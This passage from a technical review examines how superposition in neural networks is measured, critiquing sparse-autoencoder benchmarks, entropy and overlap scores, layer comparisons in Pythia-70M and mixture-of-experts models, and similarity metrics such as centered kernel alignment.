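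In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied superposition directly by keeping the 16,384 features and changing the width from 256 to 1,536 dimensions, which takes the true number of features per dimension from 64 down to about 11. For most kinds of SAE, more superposition meant worse reconstruction. The exception was Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. As superposition increased, they reconstructed the activations better but recovered the features worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that these SAEs exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Using such an SAE's reconstruction error to judge how much superposition layers have would therefore rank them in reverse order.

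### Good reconstruction with few features recovered

Korznikov and colleagues, who also ran the comparisons with frozen random dictionaries on language models, planted 3,200 features as random directions in 100 dimensions, or 32 features per dimension. About 20 features were active at a time, independently of each other. They gave each SAE the correct settings, 3,200 latents and 20 active entries, and counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

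When all 3,200 features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents over a batch instead of the number for each input, recovered only 3 but still explained about 67% of the variance. When the frequencies varied from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, all four kinds of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%.

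When feature frequencies were unequal, almost all the recovered features were common ones. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity under this distribution, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing more than 90% of the features.

These data also allow a calibration check that Korznikov and colleagues did not run. The table shows the values that several measures would give for the unequal frequencies, where the true value is 32 features per dimension.

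| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Live latents per dimension, if none are dead | 32 |
| Recovered features per dimension, at 7 to 9% recovery | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Entropy score $\psi$, from a perfect dictionary | about 8.8 |
| Average $D_i$, from all the true directions | 0.03 |
| Average $D_i$, from only the recovered features | about 0.3 |

The number of live latents exactly matches the true number of features, but only because the researchers set the dictionary width to that number. The entropy score is too low by a factor of 3.6 even with perfect recovery, since rare features add little to it. Feature dimensionality is ten times too high when computed without the features that the SAE missed.

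The set-up has unusually many active features for its layer width, which limits how far the failures apply to language models. If all 20 active features have the value 1, interference in a typical reading is about 0.45, and the simplest decoder would give about 40 inactive features a reading above 1. SynthSAEBench, where the interference is 0.21, would have almost no such false readings. Korznikov and colleagues say that a more realistic setting would only make recovery harder, since theirs leaves out correlations between features. But recovery might be easier in language models if their layers are wider relative to the number of features active together.

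The TopK result also shows that the true directions could be recovered from the data. The other SAEs had the same data and dictionary width but learned different directions that reconstructed the data moderately well. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on how many latents can be active for each input, which leaves fewer ways to reconstruct the activations with the wrong directions.

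### Can benchmark scores identify a good dictionary?

Someone measuring superposition in a language model might choose the SAE that scores best on standard benchmarks. Chanin used planted features to test whether that SAE would also have the best directions. He tested five kinds of SAE, each trained at seven levels of sparsity, for 35 in total. He also built an ideal SAE by hand, with the correct directions and activations for the 4,096 most common features, which should score highest on any sound benchmark.

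The best benchmark was sparse probing, which tries to predict a property from a few latents. On tasks involving at least one of the common features, its rank correlation with the accuracy of the SAE's directions was between 0.48 and 0.87. But it stopped distinguishing between SAEs well before they were perfect. With 16 latents per probe, nearly every trained SAE had over 99% accuracy at detecting single features, although the average similarity of their directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

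Two benchmarks that remove latents did much worse. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents associated with one category and checks whether this harms a classifier for that category more than classifiers for related ones. At its usual setting, its scores had no correlation with the accuracy of the SAEs' directions. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether removing latents can correct a classifier that has learned a misleading association. It ranked the ideal SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones, and when it removed 500 latents instead of the usual 10, SAEs with more accurate directions tended to score lower.

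Chanin could not test automatic descriptions of latents or tests of fact editing, because planted features have no meaning in words and no language model uses them. These are two of the benchmarks on which random and trained dictionaries are hardest to tell apart. On real SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, most benchmarks gave fairly steady scores across repeated runs, but that does not show that they measure the right thing.

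### A correct direction on a latent that never activates

A latent can point in the right direction and still not respond to the feature, because its encoder weights determine when it activates. Bal looked for such cases in a toy network with 8 dimensions that represented 22 of its 32 features. He trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the network's activations and paired each represented feature with the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. He counted a feature as recovered if that similarity was at least 0.90. He then presented each feature alone 500 times and checked whether its latent ever activated.

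In an SAE that kept 13 entries per input, the matched latents of 17 of the 22 features never activated. The paper's abstract describes this as 77% of the features that passed the recovery threshold, but only one of the 17 had passed it. The 77% is a share of all matches. After making the training procedure fully deterministic, Bal repeated the audit:

| SAE | Features recovered | Recovered, but latent never active |
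|---|---|---|
| 4 entries per input | 22 of 22 | 2 (9%) |
| 13 entries per input | 18 of 22 | 3 (17%) |

These rates come from one toy network and are not stable. With 13 entries, earlier runs recovered only about 11% of the 22 features, compared with 82% in the repeated audit. Bal explains that the two procedures converge to different weights, but the change is so large that the exact rates deserve little trust.

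The inactive matches are still informative about superposition, because all five involve antipodal pairs. For example, features 1 and 8 have nearly opposite directions, and both were matched to latent 78, which was active every time feature 1 was present and never when feature 8 was. Absolute cosine similarity ignores sign, so the latent's direction matched both features almost perfectly, but a TopK SAE with a ReLU activates a latent only on the positive side.

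Bal concludes that the SAE learned only one latent for each of these pairs, which would mean that counting latents misses half of the features in the simplest form of superposition. But the reconstruction error suggests that the SAE also had a latent for the other feature in each pair. If a feature is active on 5% of inputs, has values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and has a direction of length one, failing to reconstruct it adds about 0.017 to the average squared error, and failing to reconstruct two such features adds about 0.033. Earlier SAEs that kept 4 entries had a total error of only about 0.011, if Bal's reported error uses the same formula as his training code. The matching rule may have overlooked a latent that pointed the right way because another, pointing the opposite way, had a slightly higher absolute similarity. Pairing by signed similarity would show whether this happened.

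Forcing latent 78 to a negative value raised the network's output for feature 8, with little effect on other features. The latent's direction is therefore correct, and an overlap statistic that uses it would be accurate for that feature. An entropy score would be inaccurate because it depends only on the latents' activity, and this latent is inactive when feature 8 is present.

Bal also tried the method on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and law. He estimated each concept's direction from the difference in average activations between texts with and without the concept, and lowered the threshold to 0.5. Only 7 concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never activated on the texts about that concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and the true directions in GPT-2 small are unknown.

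### Measures that still need a test

Several measures have had at least a limited test against known features.

| Measure | Known case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared-length count | Toy networks, using their own weights | Correlation of 0.99 with the reference values |
| Feature dimensionality | Toy networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions | No false alarms after enough training |
| Entropy score $\psi$ | Toy networks, through an SAE | Correlation of 0.94 with the reference values |
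| Agreement between dictionaries, and dead latents | 512 planted features in 256 dimensions | Both pointed to roughly the right dictionary size |
| Description length | Planted features in 32 dimensions | The curve turned at the right dictionary size |

Comparable tests of the Superposition Index, Welch-normalized overlap, the packing degree and effective interference are hard to find. Pertl and colleagues applied the first two to trained graph networks, where they knew some of the features but not the total number. Feature dimensionality and the overlap statistics can be calculated exactly from the directions, so the untested step is using directions from an SAE. The participation ratio and effective rank of the activations need no such test, because they cannot exceed the width.

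SynthSAEBench could supply many of the missing tests, since its generator can produce anything from 128 to about a million features. But varying the layer's width, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did, would be a poor way to test a score that divides by the width. An SAE with 4,096 equally active latents that have learned nothing about the features has a $\psi$ of 16 in a layer of 256 dimensions and 2.7 in one of 1,536. The true values are 64 and 10.7. The SAE's scores are four times too low, yet they correlate perfectly with the true values because both are divided by the same width. A sound test would keep the layer's width fixed and vary the number of planted features, without revealing that number to the person who chooses the dictionary width.

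## Comparing layers, model widths and architectures

A badly calibrated score can still rank the layers of a trained language model correctly if it is wrong by the same factor in every layer. But in most comparisons so far, the layers or models also differ in something other than superposition.

### The layers of Pythia-70M

Bereska and colleagues compared the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small language model. In each layer, they studied the activation vectors output by the attention heads and by the MLP (the block that contains the layer's neurons), as well as the residual stream after the layer. They ran SAEs trained by other researchers, each with 32,768 latents, on the first 512 characters of each of 20,000 texts. The number of effective features, $F$, was highest for the MLP outputs, lower for the residual stream and lowest for attention. Across the layers, $F$ rose early, fell in the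 middle, and rose again before a final drop.

The peak was at MLP 1, where the paper gives 5,600 effective features in the text but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. The factor of 20 fits the 512 entries of the MLP's output, to which the SAE was applied, rather than the 2,048 neurons in its hidden layer.

| Effective features | Divided by 512 | Divided by 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
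| 5,600 | 10.9 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 19.5 | 4.9 |

The factor of 20 therefore comes from dividing the count of 10,000 by the width of 512. That is the right width to use because the SAE reconstructs the output vector, although the entries of this vector are weighted sums of the neurons' activities, not the neurons themselves. The description of the method doesn't explain why the two counts differ, so the score for this layer could be 11 or 20.

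The comparison between sites is more reliable than the absolute numbers, because every vector has 512 entries and every dictionary has the same width. But the SAEs may differ in sparsity and reconstruction error, and Bereska and colleagues do not report either for each site.

The residual stream after a layer is the sum of the stream before it, the attention output and the MLP output. Unless some features cancel, the stream contains everything the MLP writes as well as the features that were already there. It should therefore represent at least as many features as the MLP output, yet its $F$ is lower. This is a problem for their interpretation of the ranking, which is that MLPs store the most features.

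Entropy can produce this ranking even when the stream represents more features than the MLP output. Suppose an MLP writes 1,000 equally active features into a stream that already contains 10 strong ones, and those 10 account for 60% of the stream's total activity. $F$ is 1,000 for the MLP output but only 124 for the stream, even though the stream represents 1,010 features. The ranking in Pythia-70M may just mean that activity is spread more evenly in the MLP outputs.

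Bereska and colleagues also point out that the curve across layers resembles the "hunchback" that other researchers found for intrinsic dimension. The resemblance is loose because a hunchback has one hump and this curve rises twice. Intrinsic dimension also cannot exceed 512 here, so the two quantities could rise and fall together without both measuring superposition.

### Wider language models

Liu and colleagues compared models of different widths from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They again treated vocabulary tokens as the features, and used each token's row of the language model head, the matrix that scores every possible next token, as its direction. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, but the data were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line.

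Random directions would do the same, and a trained model could not have scored much lower. For GPT-2 small's 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, random directions give 0.00130, and the minimum set by the Welch bound is 0.00128.

The fall in mean squared overlap with width suggests that the token directions don't clump together strongly. If they shared a common component that gave them an average overlap of 0.1, the mean squared overlap would be at least 0.01 at every width. The fall doesn't show that training arranged the directions any better than chance.

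The variance of the absolute overlaps would be more informative. It is zero if all overlaps are equally large, and about $0.36/m$ for random directions. Liu and colleagues compared their toy models with random vectors and found that the better-represented features mostly had a lower variance, especially when the features were about equally common. They also calculated the variance for every language model, as a step towards the mean squared overlap, so comparing it with the random value would take almost no extra work.

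If tokens are counted as features, the number of features per dimension also depends only on width for models with the same vocabulary. GPT-2 small has 65 tokens per dimension, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,600 dimensions, has 31. The larger model may still use as much superposition or more, because it may represent many more features that are not tokens.

Random vectors cannot explain the other half of the evidence, which concerns the models' loss. In toy models with strong superposition, the error fell roughly as $1/m$ for a wide range of feature frequencies. With weak superposition, it depended heavily on how common the features were. Liu and colleagues then fitted the loss of the language models with

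$$\text{loss} = \frac{C}{m^{a}} + \text{constant}$$

where the constant depends on the model family and the dataset. They found $a = 0.91 \pm 0.04$, close to the value of 1 that the toy model predicts.

But the wider models in these families are usually deeper too. Parameter count grew as about $m^{2.5}$, whereas widening a model of fixed depth would give about $m^2$. The fit therefore cannot separate the effect of width from that of depth, and Liu and colleagues accept that depth probably contributes to the loss. Shi and colleagues conclude that the match supports Liu and colleagues' reading of the language model head but does not show what drives the loss in the rest of the network. A cleaner test would widen the layers while keeping the depth and training data the same.

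### Wider graph networks

Pertl and colleagues varied the width of a single layer and kept the rest of the network fixed. Their graphs were chains of 20 nodes, and each node had one of 16 types or none. The network had to identify which types occurred on two neighbouring nodes. They trained three kinds of graph network (GCN, GIN and GAT, which differ in how a node combines information from its neighbours) with 16 random seeds, and computed the Superposition Index and Welch-normalized overlap at each width.

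As the layer became wider, both scores fell, rose again when the width was close to 16 (the number of types), and then fell without rising again. In wide layers, the features of whole graphs came close to the best possible packing, with an index near 1. The features of individual nodes often remained about as crowded as random directions, or more so.

The rise in the middle is hard to interpret because the list of features changes with the width. Pertl and colleagues count a feature only if the network has learned it well enough, and narrow networks learn fewer. The scores usually peaked where the number of learned features stopped growing. They suggest that, around this width, the network uses its extra capacity to form new features instead of spreading out the old ones. That seems plausible, but the new features may overlap heavily and raise the average without the old ones becoming any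 more crowded. Recomputing the scores for only the features learned at every width would help settle this.

They also compared architectures at a fixed width of 16, using four features for rings of three to six nodes. Each network combines its node vectors into one vector for the graph by averaging them or by taking the largest value in each coordinate. The table gives the share of runs in which at least one pair of features had an absolute overlap above 0.9.

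| Network | Node features, average | Node features, largest value | Graph features, average | Graph features, largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 87.8% | 78.8% | 44.9% | 20.2% |
| GIN | 44.4% | 41.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |
| GAT | 64.1% | 63.0% | 10.0% | 12.2% |

Pertl and colleagues conclude that taking the largest value reduces overlap between node features in all three networks. If each percentage comes from about 250 runs, chance could easily produce the differences for GIN and GAT, so only the reduction for GCN is convincing. Taking the largest value made nearly parallel pairs more common among GIN's graph features.

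### Dropout, grokking and adversarial training

Training choices can also change a superposition score when the architecture stays the same. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, so the network can't rely on any one of them. Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 16 to 128 hidden neurons on the parity tasks described earlier, with dropout rates from 0 to 90%. More dropout always reduced the number of effective features, by up to 50%, and the effect was strongest in narrow networks.

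Earlier research had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic. Bereska and colleagues suggest that this and the lower feature count have the same cause: the network spreads each feature over several neurons so that it still works when some are dropped, which leaves room for fewer features. If so, measures of neuron polysemanticity and measures of feature count can move in opposite directions. However, accuracy also fell with dropout, so some networks may have had fewer features because they had not learned the task. Comparing networks with equal accuracy would separate these explanations.

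Grokking is a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a network has memorized its training examples. Bereska and colleagues trained a network with 48 hidden neurons to add two numbers modulo 53, using 40% of the possible pairs. The number of effective features dropped sharply when the network began to generalize. They interpret the drop as the network's switch from memorized answers to a compact rule.

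The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between $F$ and the local learning coefficient, an estimate of a model's complexity based on how its loss changes near the trained weights. This is weak evidence, since any two quantities that mostly fall during training will be strongly correlated. The timing of the drop is better evidence, because the learning coefficient declined smoothly and $F$ did not. But the result comes from one training run, and a fall in $F$ does not by itself show that the network dropped features.

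The effect of adversarial training on $F$ depended on network capacity. It lowered $F$ in single-layer networks with 8 hidden neurons and raised it in those with 512, even with ten classes. All the SAEs used the same sparsity penalty, so changes in the size of the activations may have contributed to these differences.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several networks, called experts, and a router sends each input to only a few of them. Many of the largest language models use this design because it saves computation. It could also reduce superposition, because features in different experts do not have to share dimensions.

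Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this with toy autoencoders. Each had 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, either in one ordinary ("dense") network or divided among experts:

| Network | Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Mixture | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Mixture | 10 | 2 | 2 |
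| Mixture | 20 | 1 | 5 |

They adapted the squared-length count of features per dimension to $E$ experts, of which $k$ are active:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^{e} \rVert_F^2}{m}$$

Here $W^e$ contains the feature directions in expert $e$, and $m$ is the width of one expert. The dense network had the highest score, and the score fell as the number of experts grew. The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately than the mixtures, although mixtures with more experts came closer to its accuracy.

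There is some doubt about how much of that fall is real, because Chaudhari and colleagues describe $p_e$ both as the probability that expert $e$ is used and as its average weight in the output. The formula divides by $k$, which gives a proper average over experts if $p_e$ is a probability, since the probabilities add up to $k$. The weights add up to 1, so using them makes the score $k$ times too low. If every expert represented two features per dimension, the formula with weights would give 2 for the mixture with 4 experts, 1 for the one with 10, and 0.4 for the one with 20. The score would then fall, as the reported one does, without any change in superposition.

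A smaller experiment avoids the problem because only one expert was active at a time. With 20 features of unequal importance and six dimensions in total, the dense network represented 10 features and a mixture of three experts represented 8. The mixture therefore represented modestly fewer features per dimension (1.3, compared with 1.7 for the dense network), but this counts the dimensions of all three experts. Each input passes through only two dimensions, and counting just those gives the mixture four features per dimension.

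Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for a similar effect in 12 language models, including Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which are much larger than Pythia-70M and in some cases considerably newer. They trained classifiers that could use only a few neurons to detect each of 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is probably not very polysemantic.

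Single neurons in experts often did nearly as well as larger groups, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, did better than the dense OLMo-7B. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts at a time, also did better than Mixtral, which activates 25%.

However, the comparison favours experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer for each concept, and in mixture models also the best expert, which gives those models many more chances of a high score. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. They balanced positive and negative examples before this filtering, but describe no rebalancing afterwards. A classifier that uses no neurons and labels every token positive has an F1 score of 0.67 on balanced examples, but 0.97 if 95% of the examples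 are positive. Picking the best expert would therefore tend to favour experts with mostly positive examples. Testing the dense model's neurons on the same filtered tokens would be a good control.

Even if the difference between neurons is real, the dropout results suggest that less polysemanticity doesn't necessarily mean less superposition. Results from the toy experiments and the language models are consistent, but feature counts for large mixture-of-experts models are hard to find.

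### Making a comparison fair

Shi and colleagues advise researchers to fix the distribution of the features, the kind of decoder and the permitted error before comparing how many features two layers can hold. A comparison also needs the same definition of a feature and the same input data. With SAEs, the researcher must also decide what counts as using the same dictionary, and that choice can reverse the result.

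Suppose a wide layer has 2,048 dimensions and 20,480 features, and a narrow one has 512 dimensions and 2,560 features. The true values are 10 and 5 features per dimension. Assume an SAE learns one latent for each feature until it runs out of latents, and any spare latents die. The table gives the number of live latents per dimension, which equals the entropy score if the features are equally active.

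| Dictionary | Wide layer | Narrow layer | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 latents for both | 4 | 5 | reversed |
| 4 latents per dimension | 4 | 4 | tied |
| 16 latents per dimension | 10 | 5 | correct |

A dictionary of 8,192 latents is large enough for the narrow layer but misses most of the wide layer's features. A dictionary with four latents per dimension is too small for either layer, so both scores equal the ratio the researcher chose.

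A large expansion factor, the number of latents per dimension, solves this only if the spare latents die. If, at 16 latents per dimension, the wide layer's spare latents die but the narrow layer's split its features instead, the wide layer scores 10 and the narrow layer scores 16, which reverses the ranking again. This could happen if both SAEs have the same penalty but the narrow layer has larger activations.

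It is therefore safer to try several expansion factors and plot the whole curve for each layer. A ranking of layers that holds at every dictionary width tested is more believable than one from a single width. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs of many widths, so researchers could do this on much newer models than Pythia-70M.

Matching both sparsity and reconstruction quality is harder, because the two can conflict. If one layer has 20 features active at a time and another has 60, a limit of 40 active latents is wrong for both SAEs. If each SAE gets the limit that suits its layer, their sparsity no longer matches. It then seems better to match the reconstruction error relative to each layer's variance, and to report the sparsity this required. Two SAEs with the same relative error can still miss different numbers of features, as the tests with planted features showed. A useful second check is to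 replace the activations with their reconstructions and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

The amount of data also affects the comparison. The 20,000 short texts for Pythia-70M contain about 2.5 million tokens, assuming four characters per token. A latent that is active once in ten million tokens would usually look dead in such a sample. If one layer has more of these rare features than another, a small sample will miss more of that layer's superposition.

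Finally, each score needs a random baseline. Overlaps should be compared with those between random directions, and scores from SAEs with scores from a copy of the network with randomized weights. If the difference between two layers is just as large in the randomized copy, training probably did not cause it.

### Similarity between networks

Superposition also affects comparisons not designed to measure it. Researchers often measure how similar two networks are by giving both the same inputs and comparing their activations. Two standard methods, representational similarity analysis and centered kernel alignment, calculate how similar each network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then compare these similarities between the networks. A third method uses linear regression to predict one network's activations from the other's.

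Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, show that these scores depend on how each network arranges its features. If two networks represent the same uncorrelated features, with equal variance and Gram matrices $G_a$ and $G_b$, the first two methods both give approximately

$$s = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(G_a G_b)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(G_a^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(G_b^2)}}$$

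The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two Gram matrices and sums the products. The denominator rescales the result so that identical matrices score 1.

The pentagon gives a surprisingly extreme example. Let two networks represent the same five features as regular pentagons, but in a different order. In network A, the neighbours of feature 1 are features 2 and 5. In network B, they are features 3 and 4. Every overlap of 0.309 in one network is then −0.809 in the other, and the reverse. Each row contributes

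$$1 + 4 \times (0.309 \times -0.809) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

so the similarity is exactly zero. Linear regression also fails completely to predict one network's activations from the other's. Yet the networks represent the same features with the same amount of superposition, and if the features are rare, a ReLU decoder can recover all five from either.

For random directions, the expected numerator is proportional to $m^2 d$ and the expected denominator to $md(m + d + 1)$, so the score is about $m/(m+d)$. Two networks with identical features would score only about 0.09 at ten features per dimension and 0.17 at five. Simulations with 1,000 features closely matched the theory.

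This can reverse the ranking of pairs of networks. For example, we could compare a network that has 1,000 features in 691 dimensions with two others that also have 1,000 features each. One has the same features but only 230 dimensions, and the other has 691 dimensions but shares only 80% of the features. With random directions, the expected scores are about 0.28 for the network with identical features and 0.33 for the one with partly different features. Liu, Issa and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations.

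Similarity scores also tend to rise with model size, which some researchers take as evidence that larger models learn increasingly similar features. Liu, Issa and colleagues suggest that larger models may instead compress their features less, so the scores underestimate the similarity less. The size of this effect in real networks is uncertain because their formula for random directions assumes that the two networks arrange their features independently. Networks trained on similar data may well give related features similar directions, in which case the scores would be less distorted.

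One recommendation is to compare the recovered features instead of the raw activations. On synthetic data, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that had access to the true feature values restored nearly perfect similarity, provided the layer was wide enough for the features to be recovered. SAEs trained only on activations restored much of it.

They then tested pairs of layers from the vision models DINO and CLIP. In most cases, linear regression predicted one model's activations better from the other model's SAE latents than from its raw activations. However, they had trained the two SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. The latents were also a nonlinear function of the activations and had twice as many entries. The latents could therefore give better predictions even without superposition, which makes this result weaker evidence for superposition than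 it seems.

Researchers can match features across models by comparing when latents are active. Directions in two models have no common coordinates, but both models can process the same texts, and a latent for French should be active on the French ones in either model. A poor match does not prove that one model lacks the feature, because the SAE may have missed it. Even two SAEs for the same layer often disagree, so researchers should compare the agreement between two models with the agreement between two SAEs of one model, using the same matching rule for both.
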